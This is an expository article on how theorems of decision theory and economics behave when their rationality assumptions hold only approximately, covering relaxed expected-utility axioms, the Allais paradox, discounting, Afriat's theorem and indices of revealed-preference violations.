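# How well theorems about rational agents hold up when their assumptions are only approximately true

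## What it means for a theorem about agents to hold approximately

In decision theory and game theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Both fields rest on agent theorems, in which a conclusion about an agent's beliefs, goals or behaviour follows from assumptions about its rationality or computing power. In the best-known example, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, an agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some numerical utility. Under Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976, two agents who start from the same probabilities must have equal current probabilities for an event if those current probabilities are common knowledge between them.

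No actual agent meets such assumptions exactly. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing perfect rationality with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have, and a large literature on "bounded rationality" followed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, most models in that literature leave the axioms behind and describe the processes by which agents decide. One can instead keep the theorems and ask the narrower question of whether, when an agent meets the assumptions up to a small error, the conclusion also holds up to a small error or fails outright.

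Four idealizations recur in theorems about agents. Exact rationality means that the consistency conditions hold for every choice the agent could face. For instance, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions is that an agent who prefers gamble P to gamble Q also prefers a coin flip between P and R to the same coin flip between Q and R, for every P, Q and R. Unbounded computation means that the agent already knows everything that follows logically from what it believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Exact proof means that the agent acts only on statements it has proved, such as "the other player will cooperate", and disregards any other evidence, however strong.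 Common knowledge means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, so even a little doubt about whether a message arrived can prevent it.

### Smooth and abrupt theorems

An ε-relaxation of an assumption allows the agent to violate it by at most ε. The error bound is a function δ(ε) such that if the assumption fails by at most ε, the conclusion fails by at most δ(ε). A theorem is smooth if its error bound shrinks to zero as ε does, and abrupt if the conclusion changes by some fixed amount however small ε is.

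Suppose a lottery ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and the exact assumption is that the agent is certain of rain. The relaxed assumption is that the agent's probability of rain is at least 1 − ε. An agent that offers exactly its probability of rain, in dollars, for the ticket will offer $1 under the exact assumption and at least 1 − ε under the relaxed one, so δ(ε) = ε and the result is smooth. Another agent buys the ticket for 90 cents if it is certain of rain and otherwise refuses. It buys under the exact assumption but refuses at a probability of 0.999999. Any positive ε, however small, still allows the agent to be uncertain enough to refuse. The relaxation is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how each agent's behaviour depends on its probability.

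Richard Lipton, Vangelis Markakis and Aranyak Mehta checked whether a number of established results in economics were stable under small changes, and found that some were and others were not. Lipton recounts this in his blog post *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem Is Unstable* (2009).

### "Almost" and "near"

People who study nearly rational agents often conflate two claims. The first is that the agent almost satisfies a condition, violating it by at most ε. The second is that the agent is near a perfectly rational one, which satisfies the condition exactly and whose preferences or probabilities differ from the actual agent's by at most δ. An observer can check the first claim from the agent's choices. The second involves an ideal agent that nobody has observed, but it is usually the claim people want, because it justifies using the textbook model to represent the real agent.

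A number can almost solve an equation without being close to an exact solution. At x = 0, the polynomial x² + 0.0001 equals 0.0001, so zero almost solves x² + 0.0001 = 0, but the equation has no real solution. In another post, *Nash Equilibrium for Sparse Games, Part Deux* (2009), Lipton advises against calling such a number an approximate root, however interesting it may be.

*"Almost" implies "near"* (Anderson 1986) gives general conditions under which anything that almost satisfies a condition is near something that satisfies it exactly. In a simple version, let C be a set of candidate agents, each described by a finite list of numbers such as its utilities or probabilities. Let v(x) ≥ 0 be the size of candidate x's violation of the condition, with v(x) = 0 exactly when x satisfies it. Suppose that v is continuous, so that small changes in x make only small changes in v(x), and that C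 is compact, which here means that it is bounded and contains its own boundary. Then for every distance δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that every candidate with v(x) ≤ ε lies within δ of a candidate that satisfies the condition exactly.

The proof takes a few lines, and Fajardo and Keisler (2004), in *Neoclosed Forcing*, give a general version of it:

1. Suppose the principle fails for some δ. Then for each n = 1, 2, 3, … there is a candidate xₙ in C whose violation is at most 1/n but which lies more than δ away from every exact satisfier.
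2. Because C is compact, some subsequence of these candidates converges to a point x in C.
3. Because v is continuous, v(x) is the limit of violations that shrink to zero. So v(x) = 0, and x satisfies the condition exactly.
4. The subsequence comes as close to x as one likes, which contradicts step 1.

The same argument proves that exact satisfiers exist whenever C contains a candidate with violation below every positive ε. Keisler, in *A Neometric Survey*, describes this as the common way to prove existence theorems in analysis: construct better and better approximate solutions, and let compactness supply the exact one. (The polynomial above is no counterexample. Once ε drops below 0.0001, no real number almost solves the equation, so the principle holds with nothing to apply to.)

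Anderson's version covers any condition that can be written in a certain formal language of continuous functions and closed sets, and his examples range from commuting matrices to competitive equilibria. The language in Fajardo and Keisler's version has no negation. Equations and "at least as good as" can be expressed in it, but "strictly better than" cannot be obtained by negating "at most as good as". Later mathematicians, including Brouzet and Boualem (2012) in *On what is the almost-near principle*, studied the property itself, and Chambers and Echenique (2026) applied the idea to the axioms of expected utility in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*.

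### What happens without compactness or continuity

Without compactness, a continuous function can get arbitrarily close to zero without ever reaching it. For example, 1/(1 + x) on the half-line x ≥ 0 equals 0.001 at x = 999 and keeps shrinking as x grows, but it is never zero. Because the half-line is unbounded, a sequence of ever better approximate zeros can increase forever instead of converging to an exact zero.

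An agent can face the same situation if it may name any positive whole number n and receive 1 − 1/n dollars. Naming 100 earns it within a cent of a dollar, and for every ε > 0 some choice comes within ε of a dollar. Yet no choice is best, so there is no perfectly rational choice for the almost rational ones to be near. This problem doesn't arise for gambles over a fixed, finite list of prizes, because the probabilities form a compact set. It can arise when stakes are unlimited or the future is endless, unless a further assumption rules it out, for example that the agent discounts later rewards.

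Continuity matters just as much. Rachmilevitch (2013), in *Symmetry, equilibria, and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players*, constructed a game with infinitely many players, each with finitely many moves, that has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0 but no exact equilibrium. The possible combinations of strategies still form a compact set in the usual topology, so by the proof above the payoffs must be discontinuous somewhere. Finding a proof is also discontinuous, because an agent either has one or does not, so Anderson's principle does not directly help with agents that act on proofs.

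### Smooth but useless

Even where the principle applies, the proof by contradiction shows that a small enough ε exists but not whether it is a tenth or a billionth. Anderson gives an example of strengthening the statement to relate the two amounts, but in general one must work out the error bound case by case.

The error bound can be very loose even when it shrinks to zero. For example, v(x) = x¹⁰ is zero only at x = 0, and its error bound is δ(ε) = ε^(1/10). Guaranteeing that x is within 0.1 of the zero therefore requires a violation below 10⁻¹⁰. The case still counts as smooth because the bound goes to zero as the violation does. Below are the distances from the zero that a given violation allows, for this function and two others with tighter bounds.

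| Violation ε | v(x) = \|x\| | v(x) = x² | v(x) = x¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

Reducing the violation ten-thousandfold, from 0.01 to one millionth, reduces x only from 0.63 to 0.25. So an agent with a measured violation of 0.01 is off by far more than one per cent.

The required precision can also vary without limit across similar problems. For example, the rule "add c, and stop at 1", where c is a small positive number, applies to points on the interval from 0 to 1. Its only fixed point, meaning a point it leaves where it is, is 1, but it moves no point by more than c. If c is a millionth, then 0 is within a millionth of being a fixed point, even though the actual fixed point is at the other end of the interval. Each such rule obeys Anderson's principle once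 ε is smaller than c, but no single ε works for all of them, so a theorem about the whole family is abrupt although it is smooth for every member. Etessami and Yannakakis, in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, found the same problem in games. Some games have approximate equilibria far from every exact one unless ε is so small that the number of binary digits needed to write it grows exponentially with the size of the game.

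Behavior far from what a theorem predicts can sometimes be exactly what it predicts for a slightly different problem. In *Approximate versus Exact Equilibria in Dynamic Economies*, Kubler and Schmedders (2005) gave a simple example in which approximate equilibria might lie very far from exact ones, then interpreted the approximate equilibria as exact equilibria of an economy with slightly different endowments and preferences. Similarly, a single agent that picks an option worth 0.99 over one worth 1 would be choosing perfectly if its chosen option were worth 0.01 more. Whether this is reassuring depends on whether the values are already uncertain by that much.

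### Value and behaviour

That last agent shows the difference between earning almost as much as an optimal agent and behaving like one, which many of the results depend on. An agent is ε-optimal if it earns at most ε less than it would from the best available option. If the options are worth 1 and 0.99, a 0.01-optimal agent may take either, so we can't predict its choice from knowing that its earnings are within one per cent of the best.

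If two options differ in value by 0.01, an agent that takes the worse one with probability p loses 0.01p on average, so a 0.001-optimal agent can still take the worse option one time in ten. In general, if the gap is g, then p ≤ ε/g. For a decision with a known gap, this limit shrinks in proportion to ε. But no limit below 1 holds for all possible decisions until ε reaches zero, because some decisions have a gap smaller than any positive ε, and in those the agent may do anything.

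This hardly matters to someone who only collects the earnings, but it matters a great deal to an observer trying to infer the agent's goals from its choices, because an agent that takes the 0.99 option every time looks exactly like one that prefers it. When several agents interact, the earnings can change too. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, contains a two-player game with a single exact equilibrium. If one also accepts outcomes in which a player could gain up to 1 by switching actions, another pair of actions qualifies, with very different rewards.

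### Average and worst-case error

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, each worth between 0 and 1, and loses 0.01 per decision on average. It could lose 0.01 every time, or it could decide perfectly 9,900 times and lose 1 on each of the other 100. A bound of 0.01 on the average loss permits both patterns, while a bound of 0.01 on the worst-case loss permits only the first.

A small average loss does limit how common large losses are. If the average loss is ε, then losses of √ε or more can occur in at most a fraction √ε of the decisions, since otherwise the average would exceed ε. With ε = 0.01, that means losses of 0.1 or more in at most a tenth of cases. This bound is weaker than it sounds, and it holds only for the mix of cases used to compute the average. If the 100 disastrous decisions all share a feature that was rare in the sample and becomes common later, the old average can't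 be used to estimate the new one.

The same issue arises inside a single decision when the agent randomizes. An agent that takes an option worth 1 with probability 0.99 and an option worth 0 otherwise is 0.01-optimal on average, but one of the actions it uses falls short by 1. Game theorists have separate definitions for limiting the average shortfall and limiting the shortfall of every action used. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) notes that an equilibrium that meets the average standard can be converted into one that meets the stricter, per-action standard, but the error rises from ε to the order of n√ε in a game with n players.

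We therefore learn little from hearing that an agent is "within ε of rational" unless we also know what ε measures and in what units, whether the bound holds in every case or only on average (and over which cases), and what else δ(ε) depends on. Units matter because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 turns a 0.01-optimal agent into a 1-optimal one without changing any of its choices, which is why Chambers and Echenique fix the scale before they compare two utilities. δ(ε) may also depend on the number of possible outcomes, the number of decisions, the gap between the options or the length of a proof, and any of these can make δ large even when ε is tiny.

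## Expected utility when the independence axiom nearly holds

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences over lotteries. A lottery gives each prize on a fixed, finite list some probability, and the theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, it likes P at least as much as R.
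- Continuity: if the agent prefers P to Q, it still does after any small enough change in their probabilities.
- Independence: if the agent likes P at least as much as Q, it likes any mixture of P and R at least as much as the same mixture of Q and R.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there are numbers u₁, u₂, …, one per prize, such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value Σpᵢuᵢ. Setting the worst prize at 0 and the best at 1 fixes the other numbers. The first three axioms guarantee that some continuous function ranks the lotteries as the agent does. Independence makes that function linear in the probabilities. If independence only nearly holds, the function may not be linear, and the question is how far from linear it can be.

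### The Allais paradox

In a variant of an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, lottery A pays $4,000 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, while lottery B pays $3,000 for certain. Lottery C pays $4,000 with probability 0.2, and lottery D pays $3,000 with probability 0.25. Many people prefer B to A but C to D, which no expected-utility maximizer can do. If $0 has utility 0, preferring B to A means that u(3000) > 0.8u(4000), while preferring C to D means that 0.25u(3000) < 0.2u(4000), or u(3000) < 0.8u(4000). The choices violate independence because C is a one-in-four chance of A, and D is a one-in-four chance of B.

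In the experiment that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of respondents preferred B to A and 65% preferred C to D. (Chambers and Echenique give the figures as 82% and 83%, but those belong to a different pair of questions in the same article.)

Chambers and Echenique measure the violation with a formula from cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. With parameters that George Wu and Richard Gonzalez estimated in 1996, the formula reproduces both choices. It also predicts that the agent would prefer D to C if D's chance of paying out were 27% instead of 25%. So changing one mixing probability by 0.02 brings the agent's choices into line with independence.

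### Two relaxed axioms

Chambers and Echenique turn this kind of repair into a general definition. They first put every lottery on a common scale. For each lottery p, they take the gamble between the best and worst prizes that the agent finds as good as p, and they define u(p) as that gamble's probability of the best prize. For example, if the best prize is $4,000, the worst is $0, and the agent finds $3,000 for certain as good as a 94% chance of $4,000, then the certain $3,000 has a u of 0.94. Each lottery has exactly one such probability if the agent's preferences are continuous, the best and worst lotteries are sure prizes, and the agent always prefers a higher chance of the best prize (a condition they call monotonicity).

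The first relaxed axiom is ε-reduction of compound lotteries. Suppose an agent will receive lottery p with probability λ and lottery q otherwise. An expected-utility maximizer values this at exactly λu(p) + (1 − λ)u(q). Under ε-reduction, the agent's value must differ from that by less than ε. For example, if u(p) = 0.6, u(q) = 0.2 and ε = 0.02, a fair coin flip between p and q must be worth between 0.38 and 0.42 to the agent.

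The second, ε-independence, applies when the agent finds two lotteries p and q equally good. Exact independence implies that αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r are then also equally good for any third lottery r. Under ε-independence, αp + (1 − α)r only has to be as good as α′q + (1 − α′)r for some α′ less than ε away from α.

By this definition, the Allais example needs a much larger ε than 0.02. Under the same fitted formula, lottery A is as good as about $2,070 for certain, but a 25% chance of A is as good as a 34% chance of $2,070, so ε must be at least 0.09. A value of 0.02 is enough for the four choices that people actually made, whereas ε has to cover every choice that the formula predicts. An experimenter can estimate indifference points by offering a subject steadily better alternatives and noting where the subject switches, but finitely many such measurements give only a lower limit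 on ε.

### The distance to an expected utility

Suppose there are d + 1 prizes, and let ℓ(p) = Σpᵢu(prize i) be the expected utility that agrees with u on every sure prize. Chambers and Echenique prove that under ε-reduction, u(p) and ℓ(p) differ by less than (k − 1)ε for any lottery with k ≥ 2 possible outcomes, and therefore by less than dε for every lottery. The proof is by induction on the number of outcomes:

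1. For k = 2, the claim is the axiom itself, applied to two sure prizes.
2. For larger k, treat the lottery as a mixture of its first outcome, with probability λ, and a lottery q over the other k − 1 outcomes. By the axiom, combining the two adds an error of less than ε.
3. By the induction hypothesis, u(q) and ℓ(q) differ by less than (k − 2)ε. This error counts only with weight 1 − λ, so it adds less than (k − 2)ε.
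4. The total is less than (k − 1)ε.

A small measured violation of reduction guarantees a nearby expected utility, and a converse also holds. If u is within ε of an expected utility that agrees with it on sure prizes, the agent satisfies 4ε-reduction, so a large measured violation rules out a nearby expected utility.

Under ε-independence, their bound is (d + 1)²ε. The proof replaces each outcome with an equally good mixture of the best and worst prizes. Each replacement can shift the weights by ε, so d + 1 replacements can shift each of the d + 1 weights by up to (d + 1)ε. The proof also uses monotonicity, which is missing from the theorem's statement. Whether the theorem has a converse is an open question.

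Both bounds loosen quickly as the number of prizes grows. At ε = 0.02, dε reaches 1 with 51 prizes, which is uninformative because u and ℓ both lie between 0 and 1. The bound of (d + 1)²ε is 1.28 with only 8 prizes. Under ε-reduction, however, a lottery with only three possible outcomes is still within 0.04 of its expected utility, however many prizes are on the list. Most experiments use lotteries of that sort.

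### How much the number of prizes really matters

The induction above is wasteful because it removes one outcome at a time. If we instead divide 64 outcomes into two groups of 32, then divide each of those in two, and so on, six rounds are enough, and each round adds at most ε. Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (2018), in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants*, worked out the best constants for functions that are convex up to an error of ε. Chambers and Echenique don't use this result, but it applies directly, because u − ℓ is zero at every sure prize and both it and its negative are convex up to ε. It replaces dε with κ(d)ε, where

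κ(d) = m + 2(d + 1 − 2ᵐ)/(d + 1), and m is log₂ d rounded down.

With 51 prizes and ε = 0.02, the bound falls from 1 to 0.115.

For a single lottery, Dilworth and colleagues give a bound of (H + 1)ε, where H = −Σpᵢ log₂ pᵢ is the lottery's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. If one prize has probability 0.99 and fifty others share the remaining 0.01 equally, H is 0.14, and the bound is 0.023 when ε = 0.02. A long list of prizes therefore raises the bound only slightly when nearly all the probability is on one of them.

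The quadratic bound for ε-independence can also be improved. Take a mixture of two lotteries p and q, and replace first p and then q with equally good mixtures of the best and worst prizes. Each replacement shifts the mixing probability by less than ε, so the value of the mixture changes by less than 2ε. An agent that satisfies ε-independence therefore satisfies 2ε-reduction, and its distance from expected utility is at most 2κ(d)ε. These are the bounds at ε = 0.02:

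| Prizes | ε-reduction, dε | ε-reduction, κ(d)ε | ε-independence, (d + 1)²ε | ε-independence, 2κ(d)ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.033 | 0.18 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.048 | 0.50 | 0.096 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.060 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.071 | 2.42 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 1.00 | 0.115 | 52 | 0.23 |

Some growth with the number of prizes is unavoidable. For example, suppose an agent values every prize between the best and the worst at 0.5. It values a lottery at its expected utility plus a bonus of just under 0.02 per bit of entropy among the middle prizes, multiplied by the chance of getting one of them. Mixing two lotteries adds at most one bit of entropy, so this agent satisfies ε-reduction with ε = 0.02. With 51 prizes, an even lottery over the 49 middle ones earns a bonus of about 0.112, almost the 0.115 that the bound allows. With about 34 million prizes, the bonus for such a lottery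 approaches 0.5.

For any fixed list of prizes, the relaxed theorem is smooth, with an error bound proportional to ε. But no single positive ε keeps the error small for lists of every length, so the theorem is abrupt for all lists taken together. In practice this is much less serious than dε would suggest, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

### What it costs to maximize the nearby utility

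Suppose an adviser chooses for the agent by maximizing ℓ, and u and ℓ differ by at most δ on every available lottery. Let p be the best lottery according to u, and q the best according to ℓ. Then

u(q) ≥ ℓ(q) − δ ≥ ℓ(p) − δ ≥ u(p) − 2δ.

So the agent loses at most 2δ, by its own standard, from the adviser's choice. With three-outcome lotteries and ε = 0.02, δ is below 0.04 and the loss is below 0.08. By the same argument, the agent is sure to prefer p to q whenever ℓ(p) exceeds ℓ(q) by more than 2δ. When the values are closer than that, ℓ may predict the wrong choice, and the values of C and D in the Allais example are very close.

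A loss of 0.08 is equivalent to moving 8 percentage points of probability from the best prize to the worst, so how bad it is depends on how far apart those two prizes are. Suppose the prizes are $0, $10 and $1 million, and the agent's utility is proportional to money. The difference between $0 and $10 is 0.00001 on this scale, so an ε of 0.02 is too large to predict choices where only small amounts are at stake. Predicting those choices would require removing the $1 million prize and measuring ε again.

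### When the probabilities are unknown

Often nobody tells the agent the probabilities. In the version of the Anscombe–Aumann model that Chambers and Echenique use, an option x pays the agent an amount xᵢ in state i of the world, for each of d states. The exact theory values x at v(x) = Σpᵢxᵢ, where the pᵢ are the agent's own subjective probabilities. Now let u(x) be the sure payment that the agent finds as good as x. The relaxed independence axiom allows the value of the halfway mixture (x + y)/2 to differ from the average of u(x) and u(y) by at most φ(x, y). If

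φ(x, y) + φ(2x, 2y)/2 + φ(4x, 4y)/4 + … ≤ Θ

for all options x and y, then some v of the exact form lies within Θ of u everywhere. In particular, if φ is never more than $5, the series adds up to at most $10, however many states there are.

The proof constructs v by repeatedly doubling the stakes and taking the limit of u(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ. A $5 error on a million-dollar option is negligible relative to the stakes, so the agent's behaviour at very high stakes is almost exactly linear and reveals its subjective probabilities. The result therefore depends on violations staying small relative to the stakes as the stakes grow.

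Maxmin preferences fail this condition. A maxmin agent considers a set of probability distributions and values each option by its lowest expected payment across the set. Suppose its probabilities for state 1 of two states range from 0.4 to 0.6. It values an option that pays $100 in state 1 at $40, and one that pays $100 in state 2 also at $40. But the halfway mixture pays $50 for certain, so φ must be at least $10. At ten times the stakes the discrepancy is $100, and every term of the series is at least $10, so the sum is infinite. Narrowing the range to 0.49–0.51 makes each term at least $1, so the sum is still infinite. Yet for options that pay at most $100, the valuations of an agent with this narrower range are always within $1 of those of someone who considers the states equally likely. No single dollar bound holds for unlimited stakes, where the "almost implies near" principle also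 loses its compactness.

Chambers and Echenique also give examples that do satisfy the condition. In the smooth ambiguity model, an agent is unsure which probabilities are correct and applies a curved function f to the expected payment under each candidate. If f(z) is √(1 + z²) or z − e⁻ᶻ, the curve approaches a straight line as payments grow. The agent's utility is then always within 1 of the expected payment under its average probabilities.

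The approximation becomes exact if preferences are also homothetic, meaning that multiplying all payments by the same positive number never changes the agent's ranking. Then u(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ equals u(x) for every n, so the limit v is u itself. Any violation would grow in proportion to the stakes and make the series infinite, as it does for the maxmin agent.

Another result relaxes uncertainty aversion, the preference for mixing options to hedge. If the value of a mixture of two options never falls more than ε below the value of the worse one, then the agent's utility function is within dε of one that satisfies uncertainty aversion exactly, where d is again the number of states.

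### Rewards at different dates

For choices over time, the counterpart of independence is stationarity, the condition that adding the same delay to two dated rewards doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Suppose the agent values a payment X at date t at X·d(t), with d(0) = 1. Exact stationarity means d(s + t) = d(s)d(t), which gives exponential discounting, d(t) = γᵗ. Chambers and Echenique show that if the ratio of d(s + t) to d(s)d(t) is always between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, there is a γ for which |log(d(t)/γᵗ)| ≤ ε at every date.

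This error bound is smooth and doesn't grow with the horizon. For example, if an agent discounts exponentially but takes a further 5% off all delayed payments, its ratio is at most 1/0.95, or about 1.053, and its discount function stays within about 5% of an exponential curve. But the ratio for hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + t), is 1.33 at s = t = 1 and 5.8 at s = t = 10, and it keeps growing, so no exponential curve stays close to the hyperbolic one at all dates.

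Here too, one relaxation implies the exact theory. Suppose d strictly decreases towards zero, and the violation, expressed as a payment made now, can be worth no more than a payment of Θ at date s + t. The present value of that later payment falls to zero as the date recedes, so the permitted violation does too. Chambers and Echenique prove that d(t) must then equal γᵗ exactly, however large Θ is. The agent with the 5% markdown fails this condition because its violation doesn't shrink with delay.

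In continuous time, the violation is measured as a shift in dates of at most ε. The resulting error is at most λε, where λ is an upper limit on how much the agent will give up to avoid a delay.

### The axioms that stay exact

All these results assume that completeness, transitivity and continuity hold exactly. The function u represents the agent's preferences exactly, and only its shape departs from the expected utility form. The bounds therefore don't apply to an agent that even rarely prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P, or to one that can't compare two options. Whether rationality requires completeness is disputed. Some work, such as *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021), weakens continuity, but the weaker conditions must still hold exactly.

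*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) starts from a finite set of observed choices instead of assuming a complete ranking of all lotteries. An agent repeatedly divides a budget between assets that each pay out in a different state, at prices that change from one choice to the next. The agent may use wrong probabilities each time, as long as the odds between any two states are within a factor of 1 + e of the true odds. The smallest e that explains all the choices measures the agent's distance from expected utility. Allowing errors in perceived prices or in the utility of each state, instead of in the probabilities, gives the same e. A large enough e can explain any set of choices, including intransitive ones. The main restriction is that the agent must be risk-averse.

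Prices and purchases are enough to test a given e. If two states are equally likely and the agent buys more of the asset for state 1 than of the asset for state 2, the first asset's price can be at most 1 + e times the second's. When the test links several choices, the permitted price ratio rises to (1 + e)ᵐ, where m is the number of errors that don't cancel. At e = 0.02 and m = 50, that is a factor of 2.7, so the test can miss a large discrepancy in a long chain of choices.

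A small e also limits how much expected utility the agent loses. If we scale the errors in the utility of each state to lie between 1 and 1 + e, and set the utility of receiving nothing to 0, the chosen option has at least 1/(1 + e) of the highest expected utility available. At e = 0.02, the agent gets at least 98% of that maximum.

People in experiments are much further from expected utility than this. Echenique and colleagues computed e for 3,719 subjects in three large experiments in the Netherlands and the United States. Each subject divided 25 budgets between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out. The median e in the three experiments was 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. So in at least one choice, the median subject acted as if a fair coin had a 76–79% chance of landing on one particular side, and the guarantee falls to 27–32% of the best available expected utility. Both figures describe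 a subject's worst choice. The prices in each experiment also limit how large e can get, so the medians aren't strictly comparable between experiments.

Echenique and colleagues also tested whether these choices could have come from subjects who maximize expected utility but misperceive prices. Even under the assumptions least favourable to expected utility, they rejected this explanation for only 30%, 11% and 21% of subjects in the three experiments. Those percentages depend heavily on how much misperception one considers plausible.

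## Measuring how far choices are from maximizing a utility

The bounds for expected utility assume that the agent ranks all its options consistently, but observed choices may not fit any ranking. Economists have studied this mostly with consumers, who choose bundles of goods at given prices. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) traces the approach to 1938, when Paul Samuelson showed how to think about rational choice purely in terms of observable data.

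### Afriat's theorem

Suppose we observe a consumer making several purchases. At purchase t, the consumer faces prices pₜ and buys the bundle xₜ, which costs pₜ·xₜ (the sum of each price times its quantity). If another observed bundle, xₛ, would have cost no more at those prices, then xₜ is "revealed preferred" to xₛ. The preference is strict if xₛ would have cost less, because the consumer could have bought it and had money left over.

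The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles of purchases in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

For example, suppose that when two goods cost $2 and $1, an agent buys four units of the first and two of the second, or (4, 2). When they cost $1 and $2, it buys (2, 4). It spends $10 each time, though the other bundle would have cost $8. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP.

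Anyone who maximizes a utility that increases with quantity satisfies GARP, because utility can't keep rising around a cycle and end up where it started. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a short proof that these statements are equivalent for any finite set of purchases:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
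2. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜpₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
3. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function gives each bundle at least as much utility as anything else the consumer could have afforded at the time.

In the second statement, uₜ is the utility of bundle xₜ and λₜ is roughly the value of an extra dollar at that purchase. We can define U(x) as the smallest value of uₜ + λₜpₜ·(x − xₜ) over all t. The inequalities ensure that U(xₜ) = uₜ. Any bundle x that costs no more than xₜ at prices pₜ has U(x) ≤ uₜ, so xₜ was a best affordable choice. For the agent above, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

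The theorem needs some version of "more is better". Without it, any purchases would be consistent with a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles. Concavity adds no testable restriction when the number of purchases is finite.

### Five indices

GARP either holds or fails, and in real data it usually fails, so economists have proposed many measures of how badly. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, trace the first to a paper by Afriat from 1973. Five are in common use:

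- **Afriat's critical cost efficiency index** relaxes GARP by ignoring small savings. For a number e between 0 and 1, xₜ counts as revealed preferred to xₛ only if xₛ would have cost at most e times as much. The index is the largest e at which GARP holds, or the limit if there is no largest. In the example, both strict comparisons survive until e falls to 0.8, so the index is 0.8.
- **Varian's index** allows a different e for each purchase and takes the highest possible average. Breaking the cycle in the example requires lowering only one of the two values to just under 0.8, so the index is 0.9.
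- **The Houtman–Maks index** is the largest fraction of the purchases that satisfies GARP. In the example it is one half.
- **The money pump index** is the profit that a trader could make from a cycle, divided by what the agent spent in it. In the example, the trader buys (4, 2) for $8 at the second prices and sells it to the agent for $10 at the first, then does the reverse with (2, 4). The profit is $4 on spending of $20, or 0.2.
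- **The minimum cost index**, which Mark Dean and Daniel Martin proposed in 2016, is the cost of the cheapest set of comparisons that one must ignore to remove every cycle, as a share of total spending. The cost of ignoring a comparison is the money the agent would have saved by buying the other bundle. In the example it is $2 out of $20, or 0.1.

A perfectly consistent agent scores 1 on the first three measures and 0 on the last two. Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced the money pump index in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* in 2011. When the data contain several cycles, researchers usually take the mean or median over all of them. Each cycle is counted for a single pass, not for what a trader might earn by going around it repeatedly.

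Afriat's index is quick to compute. Checking GARP at a given e is a simple linear programming problem, and a binary search finds the largest e that passes. The Houtman–Maks index is NP-hard, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), so no known method is fast on every large dataset. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment* that the mean and median money pump are also computationally hard. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone.

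These obstacles are often manageable in practice. Kader (2026) notes in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* that integer programming typically computes Varian's index, the Houtman–Maks index and the minimum cost index very quickly, and that an efficient algorithm finds the largest and smallest money pumps. To estimate the mean money pump, Kader puts the n purchases in random order many times, checks (n − 1)² cycles for each ordering, and corrects for short cycles turning up more often than long ones. The estimate converges on the exact mean, but it would need an impractical number of orderings if violations occurred only in very long cycles.

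### What a high index guarantees

GARP holds at efficiency e if and only if some strictly increasing utility function U satisfies U(xₜ) ≥ U(y) whenever y would have cost at most e times as much as xₜ. The proof uses Afriat's inequalities with xₛ − xₜ replaced by xₛ − exₜ.

In the example with e = 0.8, the changed inequalities have a solution with u₁ = u₂ and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. If a and b are the quantities of the first and second goods, the resulting utility is, up to a constant, the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b. Both purchased bundles have a utility of 8. The agent spent $10 each time to reach a utility it could have reached for $8, and it would have reached a utility of 10 if it had spent the $10 on equal quantities of the two goods.

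Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain that if the index is 0.9, there is a utility function for which the agent could never have saved materially more than 10% on any purchase while getting the same utility. They also explain that, whichever well-behaved utility function we choose, the agent could have saved 10%, or arbitrarily close to 10%, on at least one purchase.

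If we write ε for 1 − e, the theorem is smooth, with an error bound of δ(ε) = ε in money. Unlike the bounds for expected utility, this one doesn't grow with the number of options. But it limits only how much the agent overspends, so the agent's purchases may still be very different from those of any exact maximizer.

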